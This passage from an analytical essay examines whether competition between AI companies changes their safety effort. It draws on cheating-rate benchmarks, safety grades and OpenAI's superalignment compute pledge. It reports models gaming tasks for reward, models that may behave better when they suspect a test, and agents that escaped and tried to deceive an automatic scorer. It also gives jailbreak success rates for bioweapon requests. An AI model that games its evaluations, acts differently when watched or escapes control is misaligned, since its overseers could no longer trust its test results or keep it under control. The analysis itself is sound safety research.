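Training methods may simply have improved. UK AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports cheating rates for 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. That version had extra reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the desired result, and it cheated much more than a sibling model on the same tasks. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 with reinforcement learning for longer than its predecessor, and on harder tasks. Its high cheating rate could therefore be a side effect of the effort to catch up, without any cut in safety work, if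 that work grew more slowly than the training.

Customers also want reliable agents, and competition to meet that demand should do less for protection against misuse. The tracker allows a small check of this, because Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds. The rates are 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. The order is the same as for cheating, so OpenAI's advantage over Google isn't confined to what customers want. But three models are too few to settle the question, and the protection is weak in all of them. If attempts succeeded independently, someone who tried 20 times would have a 44% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards and a 72% chance of getting past Neon's.

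The most worrying explanation is that models behave better because they suspect a test. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test half the time, testers will measure a rate of 10%. If it suspects one 90% of the time, they will measure 2%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this without changing its behaviour, so the figure doesn't show that the improvement is false, but it does make a fall from 39% to 3.1% weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago.

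OpenAI's test results differ sharply from its incident record. Its models had the lowest cheating rates in December, but about 1,200 of its agents took part in the July escape that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Faisal reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The extra monitoring OpenAI introduced in August suggests that it may have fixed the problem between July and December, but the agents may also behave differently when there are a thousand of them.

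Over a longer period, the index grades rose and then levelled off. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that Anthropic got a C in the 2024 edition and the other five companies got D+ or lower. By December 2025 OpenAI had a C+ and Google a C. Over the next six months, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades for current harms rose slightly, while their grades for sharing information fell slightly. That fall would fit the experience of drug makers, which became less open under competition. But Google's grade for sharing information rose over the same months, and a change of a third of a grade may reflect little more than a new panel member.

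### Computing power and staff

Grades and test results measure what safety work achieves. How much companies invest in that work is much harder to find out. For example, the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Gan had to assume a safety share to model the race.

The best-known public number on safety investment is a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew, falling to 4% if OpenAI's computing power increased fivefold.

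The OpenAI safety team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike apparently never got the 20% of computing power it had been promised. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power, even though its use never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had dropped from about 30 to about 16.

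This is evidence that products took priority over a safety budget while the market was growing fast. Leike blamed commercial priorities rather than any particular rival, and a monopolist with more customers than it could serve would also have been short of computing power. The evidence also doesn't show what happened to OpenAI's safety investment as a whole, because other teams did safety work too. The monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August 2026 also takes about 20% extra computing power, but that is for watching models during training, while the pledge was for research.

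*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reports that Google's main team working on extreme risks grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Without knowing how fast the rest of the company's AI staff grew, we can't tell whether the share working on safety rose or fell.

### Anthropic as an entrant that competed on safety

Leike moved to Anthropic, whose founders had also come from OpenAI and had made safety the company's stated purpose. If entry can raise safety effort anywhere in AI, one would expect to see it here.

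In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, saying that the gap between it and other public models had narrowed. ChatGPT's launch thus removed much of the reason for waiting. The delay didn't ruin Anthropic, which now earns more than OpenAI, but that success can't be attributed to safety alone because it owes a lot to products that businesses find useful.

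The incumbents did follow Anthropic in some things. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write such policies. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of imitation, and the timing is consistent with it. But the British government had also asked the leading companies to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the testing organisation now called METR was promoting such policies to several of them. Some frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

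A framework is also easy to copy. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Google put more computing power or staff into safety because Anthropic had entered, and OpenAI did not deliver the promised 20% while Anthropic was catching up. Imitation may also have weakened safety commitments. Anthropic added its clause about less careful rivals six months before OpenAI did, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their pledges to pause.

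Anthropic's record on military work is mixed. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, so it has been willing to give up revenue for a principle. But according to the institute, it is also one of four companies that once banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic's example may have done some good, but the company also became another strong competitor. In Gan's model, a third company makes catastrophe more likely. In the small race, a very safe public project lowered the total risk but made the private firms less careful. Anthropic could similarly have made the industry safer on balance while adding to the pressure on OpenAI, or it could have made the industry less safe. We can't tell which, because nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic's founders had not started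 the company.

### Why the comparisons can't isolate competition

When a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, as Jan Leike did, the difference between their safety staffs shifts by two people in Anthropic's favor, but the industry does no more safety work. People who care about safety choose companies that seem to share their concern, so part of the gap between companies comes from who works there and would exist even without competition for customers.

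Challengers also differ from leaders in ways other than being behind. The Chinese challengers work under different laws, several publish their models' weights, and most of the challengers have less revenue than the leaders. Meta and xAI are the closest to a fair comparison, since both are American, have rich owners and were trying to catch the same three companies, but their grades moved in opposite directions. The attitudes of the people in charge may matter more than a company's place in the race, but two companies are too few to test this.

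Better safety records may also help firms become leaders. Businesses pay for agents they can trust, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be ahead partly because their agents cheat less. More capable models can also complete more tasks without cheating. Either explanation would give the leaders better records even if competition had no effect on any firm's safety effort.

Comparing releases from the same company would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI, for instance, has rushed out some models after a rival's launch and released others on its own schedule. If it published its testing dates, outsiders could compare the two groups and use Gray Swan's results for successive models to check whether the rushed ones cheat more.
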